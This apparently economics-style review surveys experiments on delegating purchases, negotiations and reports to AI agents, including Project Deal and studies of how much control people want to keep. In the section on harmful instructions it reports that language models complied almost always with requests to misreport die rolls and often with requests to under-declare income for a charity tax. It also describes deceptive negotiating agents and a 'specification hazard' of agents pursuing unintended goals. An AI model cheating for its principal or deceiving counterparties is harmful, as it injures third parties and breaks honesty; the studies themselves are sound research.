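People in the lottery experiment wanted different things, so in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra gave everyone the same goal, so that differences in results would come from how people instructed their agents. Participants wrote one set of instructions for an agent buying a used 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so a sale produced $4,000 of surplus to divide.

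Participants earned a $1 bonus for every $1,000 of surplus that their agents won, averaged over the two roles. They saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many test negotiations as they liked. According to eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, 299 people wrote instructions, and a separate group of 304 negotiated over the same car in person. eLLMo sells simulated customers to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in showing that instructions matter.

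According to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, 73% of the variation in results depended on which people had written the instructions. If instructions made no difference, all the variation would have come from chance in the language model. The text of the instructions could explain 63% of the variation, while measured traits such as age, personality and negotiating experience explained 17%. These figures overlap, so they don't add up to 100%.

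Imas and colleagues use "machine fluency" to mean the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues one's own goal. It seems to be a different skill from haggling. eLLMo reports that women got worse results than men when they sold the car in person, but better results when agents sold it for them. The agents didn't know the sex of the person they represented, so the difference must have come through the instructions.

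According to eLLMo, deals between agents were also less likely to split the surplus evenly (14%, compared with about 35% of deals between people), and the agents' results varied 16.5% more. People who bargain directly often seem to settle on what looks fair, while an agent may not do so unless someone tells it to.

The 73% is high partly because the experiment gave everyone the same goal, information and model, which left little except the instructions to cause differences. In a real market, the quality of the car and the buyer's other options would also matter.

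More fluency wouldn't necessarily make everyone richer, either. If the car is sold, the total surplus is $4,000 however the agents divide it, so one person's better instructions cost the other side money. The total falls only if the agents fail to agree. With better instructions, though, the bicycle buyer who forgot to mention their height would have got a frame that fitted, which would have created surplus without taking any from the seller.

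Imas and colleagues also describe a "specification hazard", the risk that incomplete instructions will leave an AI agent pursuing something other than what its principal wants. When a company hires a person, economists worry about moral hazard, the risk that the employee will quietly slack off, and companies can respond by paying for results. But an AI agent earns no wages, and its principal can't see what its training has led it to pursue.

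For example, an agent told to "get the best deal possible" for the Camry might give too much weight to avoiding conflict and accept $18,500. If the buyer would have paid $21,000, the seller has lost $2,500 but sees no sign of it, because the price is above the trade-in value and the seller never learns what the buyer would have paid.

Outside the laboratory, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) analyses transcripts of people using AI and finds that skilled users negotiate with the system and refine its output, while less skilled users rarely do. People who delegate fully have less opportunity to make such corrections. How an agent collects instructions may also matter. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude interviewed people before trading their belongings, differences in instructions had only a weak effect.

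### Which negotiating instructions did well

A competition run mainly from MIT provides evidence on what good negotiating instructions contain. The version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000 negotiations between agents designed by people from over 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, describes the design in detail. Its 253 participants, recruited through LinkedIn and negotiation courses, competed for recognition, access to a training course and admission to a conference. All their agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

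Participants practised on simple sales and a tenancy negotiation, revised their instructions and submitted a final version. Each agent then negotiated with every other agent over a tenancy, a job offer and the sale of a chair. The tenancy and the job involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant might accept a higher rent in return for an earlier moving date that the landlord didn't mind.

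Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often, and they earned more overall in negotiations that covered several issues. But they got less from the deals they made. Dominant agents got more from their deals, but the two sides had less to share.

Closing more deals can make up for slightly worse terms. An agent that gains $40 per deal and reaches agreement 80% of the time earns an average of $32 per negotiation, while one that gains $50 per deal but reaches agreement half the time averages $25.

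The designer of one entry, "The Art of the Deal", told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents often walked away from it. Another, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport as a therapist would, then use what it learned to get as much as possible. It did well at both reaching deals and winning value for itself.

Before every negotiation, the overall winner, "NegoMate", worked out its aims, how much each issue mattered and when it should walk away. In the 2025 results, it reached agreement 81% of the time. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for value won and the 99th for value created with the other side.

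The entry that won the most value for itself tricked other agents into revealing the offers they were prepared to make. The agents it dealt with rated it among the worst 4% to negotiate with, which lowered its overall score. Its designer worked for a company that builds AI negotiators. Newer models may be harder to fool this way, which would make such expertise less valuable.

Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that may walk away from rude opponents more readily than other models would. The rankings were also based partly on how satisfied the other side was, which matters more to a company that deals with the same suppliers every year than to someone selling a chair to a stranger.

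### Instructions that harm other people

An instruction can also get the principal exactly what they want at someone else's expense. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported each one, earning from one cent for a reported 1 up to six cents for a reported 6. Reporting all ten rolls honestly earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

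In the first study, 597 US participants either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to simple software. Those who delegated wrote a rule for each roll, chose example data for the software to learn from, or set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How the person reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Personally | 95% |
| By writing rules | About 75% |
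| By choosing examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal | About 15% |

Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" is openly asking for a lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit gets a similar result without having to spell out the lie, which Köbis and colleagues argue makes cheating feel less dishonest. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were much the same.

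The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the dial. Any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, including the middle one, which someone might choose without planning to lie. But a person writing rules had to enter at least one false number to be counted as cheating.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write ordinary instructions for human and AI agents. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked human and AI agents about equally often. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests across this and a later study, although refusing cost them money.

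In the later study, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. This time, they did ask machines to cheat slightly more than they asked humans to. On average, they intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human 85.0%. For every $100 earned, the Red Cross would get about $29.00 through a machine or $29.75 through a human, compared with $35 from honest declarations. Machines complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing.

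These losses are an externality. Some human employees refuse to cheat for their employer, and an employer who replaces them with software loses that check.

Providers can add rules against cheating, but a general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on most models in the die-roll test. The most effective message banned misreporting die rolls and came at the end of the user's instructions. Providers would struggle to write such a specific ban in advance for every kind of cheating. They have more control over how people give instructions, and could avoid offering a profit dial that lets people request a lie without noticing. They could also let people choose not to delegate, since 74% of participants in the last two studies said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

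Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants let a language model decide for them about 41% of the time on average when others couldn't tell, and delegating had no significant effect on payoffs. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found more cooperation when people delegated in a game about avoiding a shared loss. These experiments tested cooperation and sharing rather than lying for profit.

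### What better models would leave unsolved

Even a very capable agent has to fill the gaps in its instructions, but Ellis and Huang's results suggest that an agent can learn as much from asking a couple of well-chosen questions as from a paragraph of instructions. A provider could build those questions into an agent without waiting for a better model.

Wrong expectations are harder to correct, because the mistake is the user's. It might help to give users a preview of what the agent would have chosen in five recent cases, so they could compare it with their own choices before delegating. Ellis and Huang's participants had no such preview, which may be one reason they chose between agents so poorly.

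Differences in fluency might shrink as models improve. Changing the model made little difference to the car negotiations, but according to Bronevetsky's notes, training agents specifically to negotiate could make results depend less on how people word their instructions. Buyers and sellers would still have conflicting interests, and people would still be tempted to have their agents cheat for them.

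The experiments are less informative about how large these problems are. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the die rolls. A false tax return can save thousands of dollars but can also lead to prosecution, so taxpayers might cheat more or less than the participants did. The bonus for the car negotiation was at most about $4, and someone selling their own car would probably spend longer on the instructions.

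Online samples may instead overstate how well people direct agents. Ellis and Huang excluded anyone who failed a comprehension quiz, and He and colleagues accepted only people who had completed at least ten studies on Prolific with a 95% approval rate. These samples probably leave out people who struggle with written instructions or rarely use computers, who may have the most trouble directing an agent.

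As in Ning's simulation, accuracy doesn't measure how much people lose from the mistakes. In the lottery experiment, predictions based on instructions were wrong on 5% of the easy questions, and predictions based on past choices were wrong on 1%. Those errors could matter more than the larger number of errors on hard questions.

Most participants also had only one short session, so the experiments can't show whether months of seeing what an agent bought would correct people's expectations.

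## Experiments and surveys: how much control do people want to keep?

Some people may turn down an AI agent even when they expect it to choose well, because they would rather decide for themselves. Economists call the benefit of deciding, apart from any effect on the result, the intrinsic value of a decision right. In the first experiments to measure it, people delegated to other people.

### Paying to stay in charge

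Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model of a head office and a manager into a game played for money, mostly by students in Zurich. A principal and an agent saw 36 cards on a screen. One lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, one paid the principal 40 points, another paid the agent 40, and the rest paid nothing. Each player could buy a chance of seeing every card, and a better chance cost more. The principal started with the right to pick the card but could give that right to the agent before either bought a chance to see the cards.

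In two of the four versions, the agent's favourite card also paid the principal 35 points. Delegating was more profitable in these versions because the agent would search harder and the principal could spend less on searching. In the version where delegating had the largest advantage, a principal would in theory earn an average of 25.6 points by delegating and 23.3 by keeping control. Yet principals delegated in only about 40% of the cases where it would have been more profitable.

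Low expectations of the agent don't explain this. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they thought the agent would search, and in a clear majority of cases delegating was profitable even by the principal's own estimate. Being overruled seems to have bothered people more. Sometimes a principal who had delegated found the 40-point card, but the agent picked the other one. These principals were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had found nothing, although both groups earned the same from the agent's card. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people keep control partly to avoid regretting that they gave it up.

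If the same is true of AI agents, a buyer who has already found a favourite bicycle may be more reluctant to delegate than one who hasn't looked at any listings.

This experiment doesn't fully isolate the value of control, because keeping control and delegating also expose the principal to different risks. To account for this, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, first asked principals for the lowest effort by the agent at which they would delegate. At that level, a principal should find keeping control and delegating equally attractive. Each option amounts to a lottery with known prizes and odds, and the same people later put a money value on each lottery with no decision attached.

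Suppose someone finds the two options equally attractive in the first step, but later values the lottery from keeping control at $10 and the one from delegating at $11.70. The right to decide must have been worth $1.70 to them. The average gap in the experiment was also about 17%. The method doesn't depend on what people expect of the agent, because they set the required effort themselves. Their attitude to risk can't explain the gap either, since it affects their choices in both steps.

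*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes experiments in France and Japan on why people value control over decisions. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake. The researchers tested for a desire for power, for independence from others and for self-reliance, and only self-reliance had a significant effect. People who want to rely on themselves might be as reluctant to depend on software as on a colleague, so they may still value control when the agent is a machine.

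### An advisor, a coach and a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use AI help when they can choose how much control to keep. Its 243 participants played a bargaining game in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours, and only the player knew how much each colour was worth to them. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer chose one of them at random to make the trade. After nine turns, players kept whatever value they had gained. They received $10 plus a bonus that averaged $4.50.

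Every group played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help. The advisor recommended a move, which the player could submit, change or ignore. The coach waited for the player to draft a move and then commented on it. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but couldn't stop the move. In this report's terms, the advisor is assistance and the delegate is full delegation for a single turn, and the experiment didn't test the approval level.

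All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could use the AI or play by hand on any turn, and the other players couldn't tell which they had chosen. The last column of the table is the group's total gain as a share of the maximum possible. The figure for no AI comes from 72 groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules.

| | Preferred for future games | Offers made with AI | Share of possible gain |
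|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | 55% | 54% |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | 56% |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | 62% |
| No AI | 21% | None | 54% |

People preferred the advisor by a wide margin, but groups earned most with the delegate. The average player gained about 16% more with access to the delegate than with no AI, or roughly 65 cents on a typical bonus, but the evidence for this gain is only suggestive. If the delegate made no difference, a group result this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, or 10% after correcting for the three kinds of help Zhu and colleagues tested.

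Zhu and colleagues also estimate that using the delegate, rather than just having access to it, raised a player's gain by about 24%. They divided the average gain by the share of players who used the delegate for at least one offer. This isolates the benefit of using it only if other players' use had no effect, and Zhu and colleagues argue that it did.

They attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter". People like cautious, even-looking trades, such as one chip for one chip, and edit or ignore suggestions for larger, more profitable ones. Only 30.5% changed their offer after hearing the coach's comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players stuck to their first answer 96% of the time.

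The filter explains the coach's results better than the advisor's. Players who asked the advisor for an offer submitted it unchanged 71% of the time. Advisor and delegate games had about the same number of completed trades that began with an AI offer, and the joint gain from those trades was almost the same (3.20 and 3.29). The joint gain from trades that people proposed by hand differed more, at 2.68 in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games.

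Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a spillover, in which the delegate's good offers improve trading for everyone. But the advisor put about as many good trades into the market without the same effect. Players may instead have handed their hardest turns to the delegate and kept the easy ones. The AI also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players using the advisor or coach less time to consider what it had written.

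Simulated games provide another reason to doubt that removing the human filter explains the whole gain. When the AI took the place of every player, it achieved 59.5% of the possible gain, compared with about 62% for groups that had the delegate but still made half their offers by hand. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the delegate's true advantage could easily be smaller than the table suggests.

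### Did the delegate help people who did not use it?

In games that offered an AI delegate, about 35% of players never used it to make an offer. These players gained 22% more than players in the earlier games without AI, while those who did use the delegate gained 12% more. One would expect the opposite if the delegate were exploiting people who bargained for themselves.

The 22% could also be due to chance, with a p-value of about 0.05 before correcting for multiple comparisons and 0.16 after. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that because these players chose not to use the AI, they may already have been better bargainers. They suggest randomly assigning some players to delegate, which would show whether the others really benefit.

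If the benefit is real, it is a positive externality, and people will delegate less than would be best for the group because they ignore what others gain. That would be the reverse of the job market example, where each applicant's agent makes things worse for everyone else. A trade in the chip game needs two willing players, so a better offer helps both, whereas job applications compete for an employer's attention.

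### What people say they would hand over

People may feel differently about everyday tasks than about bargaining over chips. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026. Each person rated nine of the survey's 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of a task participants would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

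In 15% of the answers, people wanted the AI to do the entire task, and in 16% they wanted it to do none of it. The rest were in between.

| | Entire task | None of it | Average, from 0 (none) to 4 (entire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 21% | 10% | 2.40 |
| Communication | 25% | | 2.37 |
| Personal finance | 17% | 19% | 2.07 |
| Work | 11% | | 1.96 |
| Mental health | 10% | 32% | 1.51 |

Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of willingness to delegate. After adjusting for the other factors measured, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 more points of desired automation. Having used AI for the same task before was associated with 0.16 more points, and each extra point of expected savings with 0.07 more. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with 0.08 fewer points. Concern about privacy made no difference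 once the other factors were included.

People who wanted the AI to take the lead also wanted more automation, but the two survey questions measure nearly the same preference. The survey can't show that trust causes people to delegate, because someone who already likes the idea of an AI booking their flights may report more trust in it for that reason.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps control of important decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, people explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision in only 8.8% of the written answers. They asked the AI to carry out the task in 48% of answers and to help or work alongside them in 66%, with some answers including both requests.

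The 8.8% probably understates how many people want a veto. The question was about how the AI should perform the task, so people who took a final check for granted had little reason to mention it. Only people who wanted the AI to do at least some of the task were asked. Most respondents already liked AI and used it often. However, none had to experience the interruptions that approval would bring.

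### Regret over an email that went out

People ask for a veto much more often after seeing an agent act without one. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students give five tasks to OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The tasks used made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

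| | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students raised the concern that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without permission, even if it did the job well. A milder case arose in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

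Sending the email was part of the task, so the agent hadn't disobeyed anyone. One student admitted telling it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The instruction didn't say whether to pause before sending, and the students wanted to keep that decision, a residual control right, for themselves.

High stakes alone don't seem to make people want the agent to ask first. Submitting the wrong assignment could lose a student marks, yet students had little wish to be asked in that task, where the agent only reported which file was ready and the student could check it before doing anything. The email, by contrast, reached another person and couldn't be taken back. A payment to a private seller is similar, but an order that the buyer can cancel for free within 24 hours is closer to a draft.

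The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the students' discomfort may have been about quality. Because the tasks differed in several ways, Pochampally and colleagues can't tell whether students objected mainly to the action being irreversible or to someone else seeing it. Twenty computer science students at one university are a narrow sample, although they should be more comfortable with software than most people.

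### Is reluctance to delegate a mistake?

Suppose that buyers would be $12 better off, counting both money and time, if they let an agent buy a bicycle outright instead of choosing from its shortlist. One buyer knows this but would pay $15 for the satisfaction of choosing, so keeping control leaves this buyer $3 better off overall. Another buyer doesn't care who chooses but wrongly believes that delegating would leave them $5 worse off, so this buyer loses $12 by refusing. A measure of consumer surplus that counts only money and time would show a $12 loss for both.

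More generally, let g be the true gain from delegating, b the gain the person expects, and v the value they place on keeping control. If they weigh these consistently,

they refuse when b < v, and refusing is a mistake when g > v

A person can have both motives. Someone with v = $5, b = $4 and g = $12 values control, but would delegate if they knew how good the agent was.

Zhu and colleagues think that "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they perform better, best explains their results. Earlier research found that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can modify its output, which fits the popularity of the advisor. Zhu and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the AI's ability can't explain why people prefer to be able to override a better system. But they deliberately didn't tell players that the system was better, and players wouldn't have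 learned much from a single game with each kind of help, so wanting to be able to override it was quite reasonable.

Some of the evidence does point to beliefs. Players who trusted AI more before the game used it more, and in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, trust mattered far more than worries about fulfilment. But the survey's question about fulfilment was about enjoying a task, and someone who hates comparing bicycles may still want the final say over which one to buy.

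The older experiments are stronger evidence that people value control for its own sake. In Fehr and colleagues' experiment, principals kept control even when their own estimates implied that they would do better by delegating. Bartling and colleagues' method rules out mistaken beliefs about the agent as an explanation. But the agents in these experiments were people, and principals might be more or less reluctant to delegate to AI.

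Regret is harder to classify. If someone really would be miserable after a delegated decision went wrong, avoiding that misery is a benefit and belongs in v. If they expect to be miserable but would get over it quickly, they have misjudged their own feelings. Caution can also have practical benefits that the chip game leaves out. An employee who lets an agent negotiate a contract may take the blame for its errors, and a modest offer may help preserve a relationship with a supplier.

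Even if keeping control is worth the money a person gives up for it, other people may lose money too. If the delegate in *Choose Your Agent* really improved trading for everyone, a player who refused it reduced the other players' earnings as well as their own.

A direct test would show a random half of the players how much people had earned with each kind of help, then ask all players what they expected to earn before they chose. If the informed players switched to the delegate, their earlier reluctance came mostly from their beliefs about earnings. If they understood the figures and still preferred the advisor, they would be giving up money for control or for something else not reflected in the bonus. Raising the amount they had to give up to keep control from 60 cents to $2 and then $5 would show how much they valued it.

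Researchers could then use Bartling and colleagues' two-step method to check whether that value remains once differences in risk are removed. They would ask each participant how well an AI agent must perform before the participant would delegate to it, and later have the same person value the resulting lotteries with no decision attached. Running the test with a human delegate as well would separate a dislike of algorithms from a wish to decide for oneself.

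Repeating the choice over several months would also help, but the result would be harder to interpret. A person who starts delegating after fifty good purchases may have learned that the agent is competent, or may have stopped caring who makes the purchases.

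## Trials with real goods and money

Participants in the experiments so far could lose a bonus, but nothing they already owned. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a trial with more at stake. For a week, AI agents bought and sold its employees' belongings in a marketplace called Project Deal. If an agent sold someone's bicycle, the owner brought it in and handed it over.

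### Four versions of one market

The 69 volunteers worked in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, the prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The company turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent and gave each person a $100 budget. Afterwards, everyone received a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

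The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software gave them turns at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal, and they haggled in ordinary language. This was full delegation, because the agents never consulted their owners, who could not step in or refuse a deal. Anthropic says it does not think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

Four versions of the market ran in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one version, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and participants learned which it was only after answering a survey about all four.

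In the real market, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. The goods included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, and one agent arranged a free day out with a colleague's dog. People were broadly satisfied, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for a service like this.

The $4,000 is the total amount paid, not a measure of how much better off anyone was. A snowboard that sells for $60 adds $60 to the total even if the buyer already has the same one, as happened to one participant. Measuring the gain would require knowing what each item was worth to its buyer and its seller.

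Project Deal also had no comparison group that traded without agents, whether by haggling in person or using an ordinary noticeboard. About a third of the listed items sold, but we don't know whether colleagues trading for themselves would have sold more. They would almost certainly have spent longer on it, so saved effort may have been the main benefit, but Anthropic did not compare the time spent either.

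### What the stronger model was worth

Project Deal is more informative about the difference between the two models because it assigned them to people at random. The table shows how results changed when a person's agent ran on Opus instead of Haiku.

| | Difference with Opus | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 5.7% |
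| Price when selling the same item | +$2.68 | 3.0% |
| Price when buying the same item | −$2.45 | 1.5% |

Across the four markets, the median price was $12 and the average about $20, so a couple of dollars per item is noticeable. The largest gaps were much wider. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid up the price, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35 after a buyer negotiated.

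The price estimates are less reliable than the deal counts. People were randomly assigned a model, but agents were not randomly paired to trade. Anthropic notes that if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades, the estimates may overstate how much better they haggled. Anthropic also sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that the more expensive one gets better deals.

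Most of the price difference is a transfer between buyer and seller. One participant's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when a Haiku agent represented the seller and for $65 when an Opus agent did. The extra $27 came out of the buyer's gain, so total surplus was the same.

Extra deals are different, because a sale that would not otherwise have happened creates new surplus. But the two extra deals that Opus users made may have come partly at the expense of Haiku users, who were competing for the same ruby and snowboard. Of the 782 deals across the four markets, 186 were in the real, all-Opus market. The three practice markets, two of which included Haiku agents, averaged 199. Four markets are too few to settle whether stronger agents increase trade overall, but these totals do not suggest that they did.

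The average participant made just under three sales and three purchases per market, so at the estimated price differences, they would have gained about $14.50 from having the stronger model. If upgrading from Haiku to Opus cost $5, anyone with a Haiku agent would have benefited from doing it. But when both sides have Opus, the seller's $2.68 advantage and the buyer's $2.45 advantage nearly cancel out. If everyone upgraded, prices would barely change and each person would be $5 poorer, unless stronger agents also found better matches. People who could not afford the $5 would be worse off than if nobody had upgraded.

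### Would anyone notice?

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with the deals Opus made, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage.

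Participants' rankings of the four sets of purchases and sales, from best to worst, support this less firmly. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other, and 17 of them ranked their Opus market higher. That fits with most people seeing a modest difference, but it could also be luck, since at least 20 of the 28 would have had to agree for the usual statistical test to rule out chance. The fairness scores also have a weakness, because an average near the middle can hide deals that were lopsided in opposite directions.

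However, these participants were in an unusually good position to notice, because they saw the results of all four markets. The seller of the ruby could compare $65 with $35. In an ordinary market, the seller would have seen only the $35, just as the Camry seller never learns what the buyer would have paid. If people cannot tell that their agent is weak, they have no reason to switch, and competition among providers will do less to protect them.

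The negotiating style people asked for made little difference. One volunteer wanted to seem nice, not like a haggler, while another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After allowing for that, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, and aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell.

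Anthropic acknowledges some tension between this result and the finding by Imas and colleagues that instructions matter a great deal. One reason the results could differ is that Project Deal compared only aggressive instructions with the rest, while Imas and colleagues counted every difference between people's instructions. Claude's interview may also have drawn similar information out of people who would have written very different instructions on their own. The agents did follow requests about style. One man asked his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it haggled over a folding bicycle in character.

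The participants were volunteers who all worked at the same AI company, so their satisfaction and the 46% figure are hard to apply to the public. The choice of participants does not undermine the comparison between the models, because the same people used both. Colleagues also have little reason to cheat people they will see again, and the $100 was a gift, so participants may have minded less about getting a poor price.

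### What the agents did not know

Claude learned enough about one man's tastes from a short interview to pick a snowboard he liked, but it didn't learn that he already owned the same one. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a follow-up that measured how much harm such gaps in knowledge cause.

Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on a trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten of the books so the researchers could check how well the agent understood their taste.

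Ten books make 45 pairs, and on average the agent ordered 61% of them, or about 27, the same way as its owner did. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but random guessing would get half right.

The agents traded well given what they knew. In *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the books that the 201 participants ended up with scored 0.55 by the participants' own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. Imprecise information about preferences accounted for 85% of the shortfall. If that figure is taken at face value, agents that traded perfectly on the same information would have raised the score only to about 0.60.

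Anthropic also re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected how well agents negotiated more than the instructions did. But better negotiation could address only a small part of the problem. To get users better books, a provider would probably do more by asking them a few extra questions than by giving them a stronger model.

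This is also a reason to be careful with Project Deal's price figures. Prices show how well an agent haggled, but saving $2.45 on a snowboard does the owner little good if they didn't want it. The books show whether people got something they wanted.

### Rules for live marketplaces

AI agents have begun to trade in marketplaces outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues, citing the *Project Swap* report, say the first of these marketplaces combine tests of the agents with rules on registration, rate limits and failed deals. These rules address problems that theory and simulation had predicted. A rate limit, for example, caps how often an agent can act, so that a few busy agents don't crowd out the others.

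A market's rules can also affect how much a stronger model is worth. Chen and colleagues simulated a prediction market, in which traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a given event happens. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5 read the news and traded for their principals. Another program, the monitor, gathered evidence about the event. When the market paid the monitor only for new evidence, principals with Sonnet earned $12.50 more per round of trading than principals with Haiku. When it paid for every report, the gap was $2.90, and the true difference could have been zero.

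In a larger set of simulations with simpler traders, paying for every report flooded the market with repeated reports, and the average number of contracts settled wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22. Sonnet's advantage shrank in a market that was probably working less well for everybody, so the result doesn't show that paying for every report is a good way to protect people with weaker agents. The comparison between the two Claude models also covers only six simulated worlds.

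Another rule collected orders and settled them together at one price, so speed mattered less. With simple traders, slow participants went from an average loss of 3.4 to a gain of 9.2. When Claude agents traded, slow participants still lost a little on average. A marketplace that adopted the rule to protect people who trade by hand would therefore need to test it with the agents actually in use.

Both the market's rules and the agent's provider influence how hard an agent bargains for its owner. In October 2026, *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms before sending its own agents to bargain, to learn how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. A buyer might prefer an agent that takes every dollar it can, and so could see such restraint as misalignment, even if it makes the market better for people with weaker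 agents.

### Help with a tax appeal

The trials at Anthropic all used its own staff. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in Texas on ordinary households with real tax bills. American homeowners pay property tax on the value that officials assign to their home, and they can appeal if they think that value is too high. Some hire a human agent to appeal for them. The experiment tested whether an AI chatbot would help people appeal without hiring an agent.

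Researchers recruited 645 households in Dallas County and gave them all a website with information about their own case, filing instructions and evidence to support an appeal. For a random half, the website also had a chatbot that could answer questions and give tailored advice. This was assistance rather than delegation, because the households decided whether to appeal and filed the papers themselves.

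Of the households given access to the chatbot, 78% started a conversation with it. Access raised the share that filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%, or about 29 extra households out of roughly 320. If the chatbot made no difference to households that never opened it, it raised the share by nearly 12 percentage points among those that did.

The comparison is demanding because the other households already had the facts, the instructions and the evidence. Records of what people clicked and asked suggest that the chatbot helped them judge the information and act on it. Someone might know that similar houses nearby have lower valuations and still be unsure whether that makes an appeal worth filing. Huang and Xiao's simulated renters, who read the terms but forgot to cancel the add-on, also needed help acting more than they needed information.

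The increase was smaller among less-advantaged households, which Holz and colleagues regard as suggestive evidence that the chatbot widened existing disparities. In Project Deal, people did worse because they had a weaker model, but everyone in the Dallas County chatbot group had the same one. If a public body offered every homeowner a free assistant, the better-off could still benefit most.

The 9.1-point increase counts appeals filed, whether or not they succeeded, so it doesn't show how much money anyone saved. Some of the extra filers may otherwise have hired a human agent. They would save the agent's fee, but the total number of appeals would rise by less than the headline figure.

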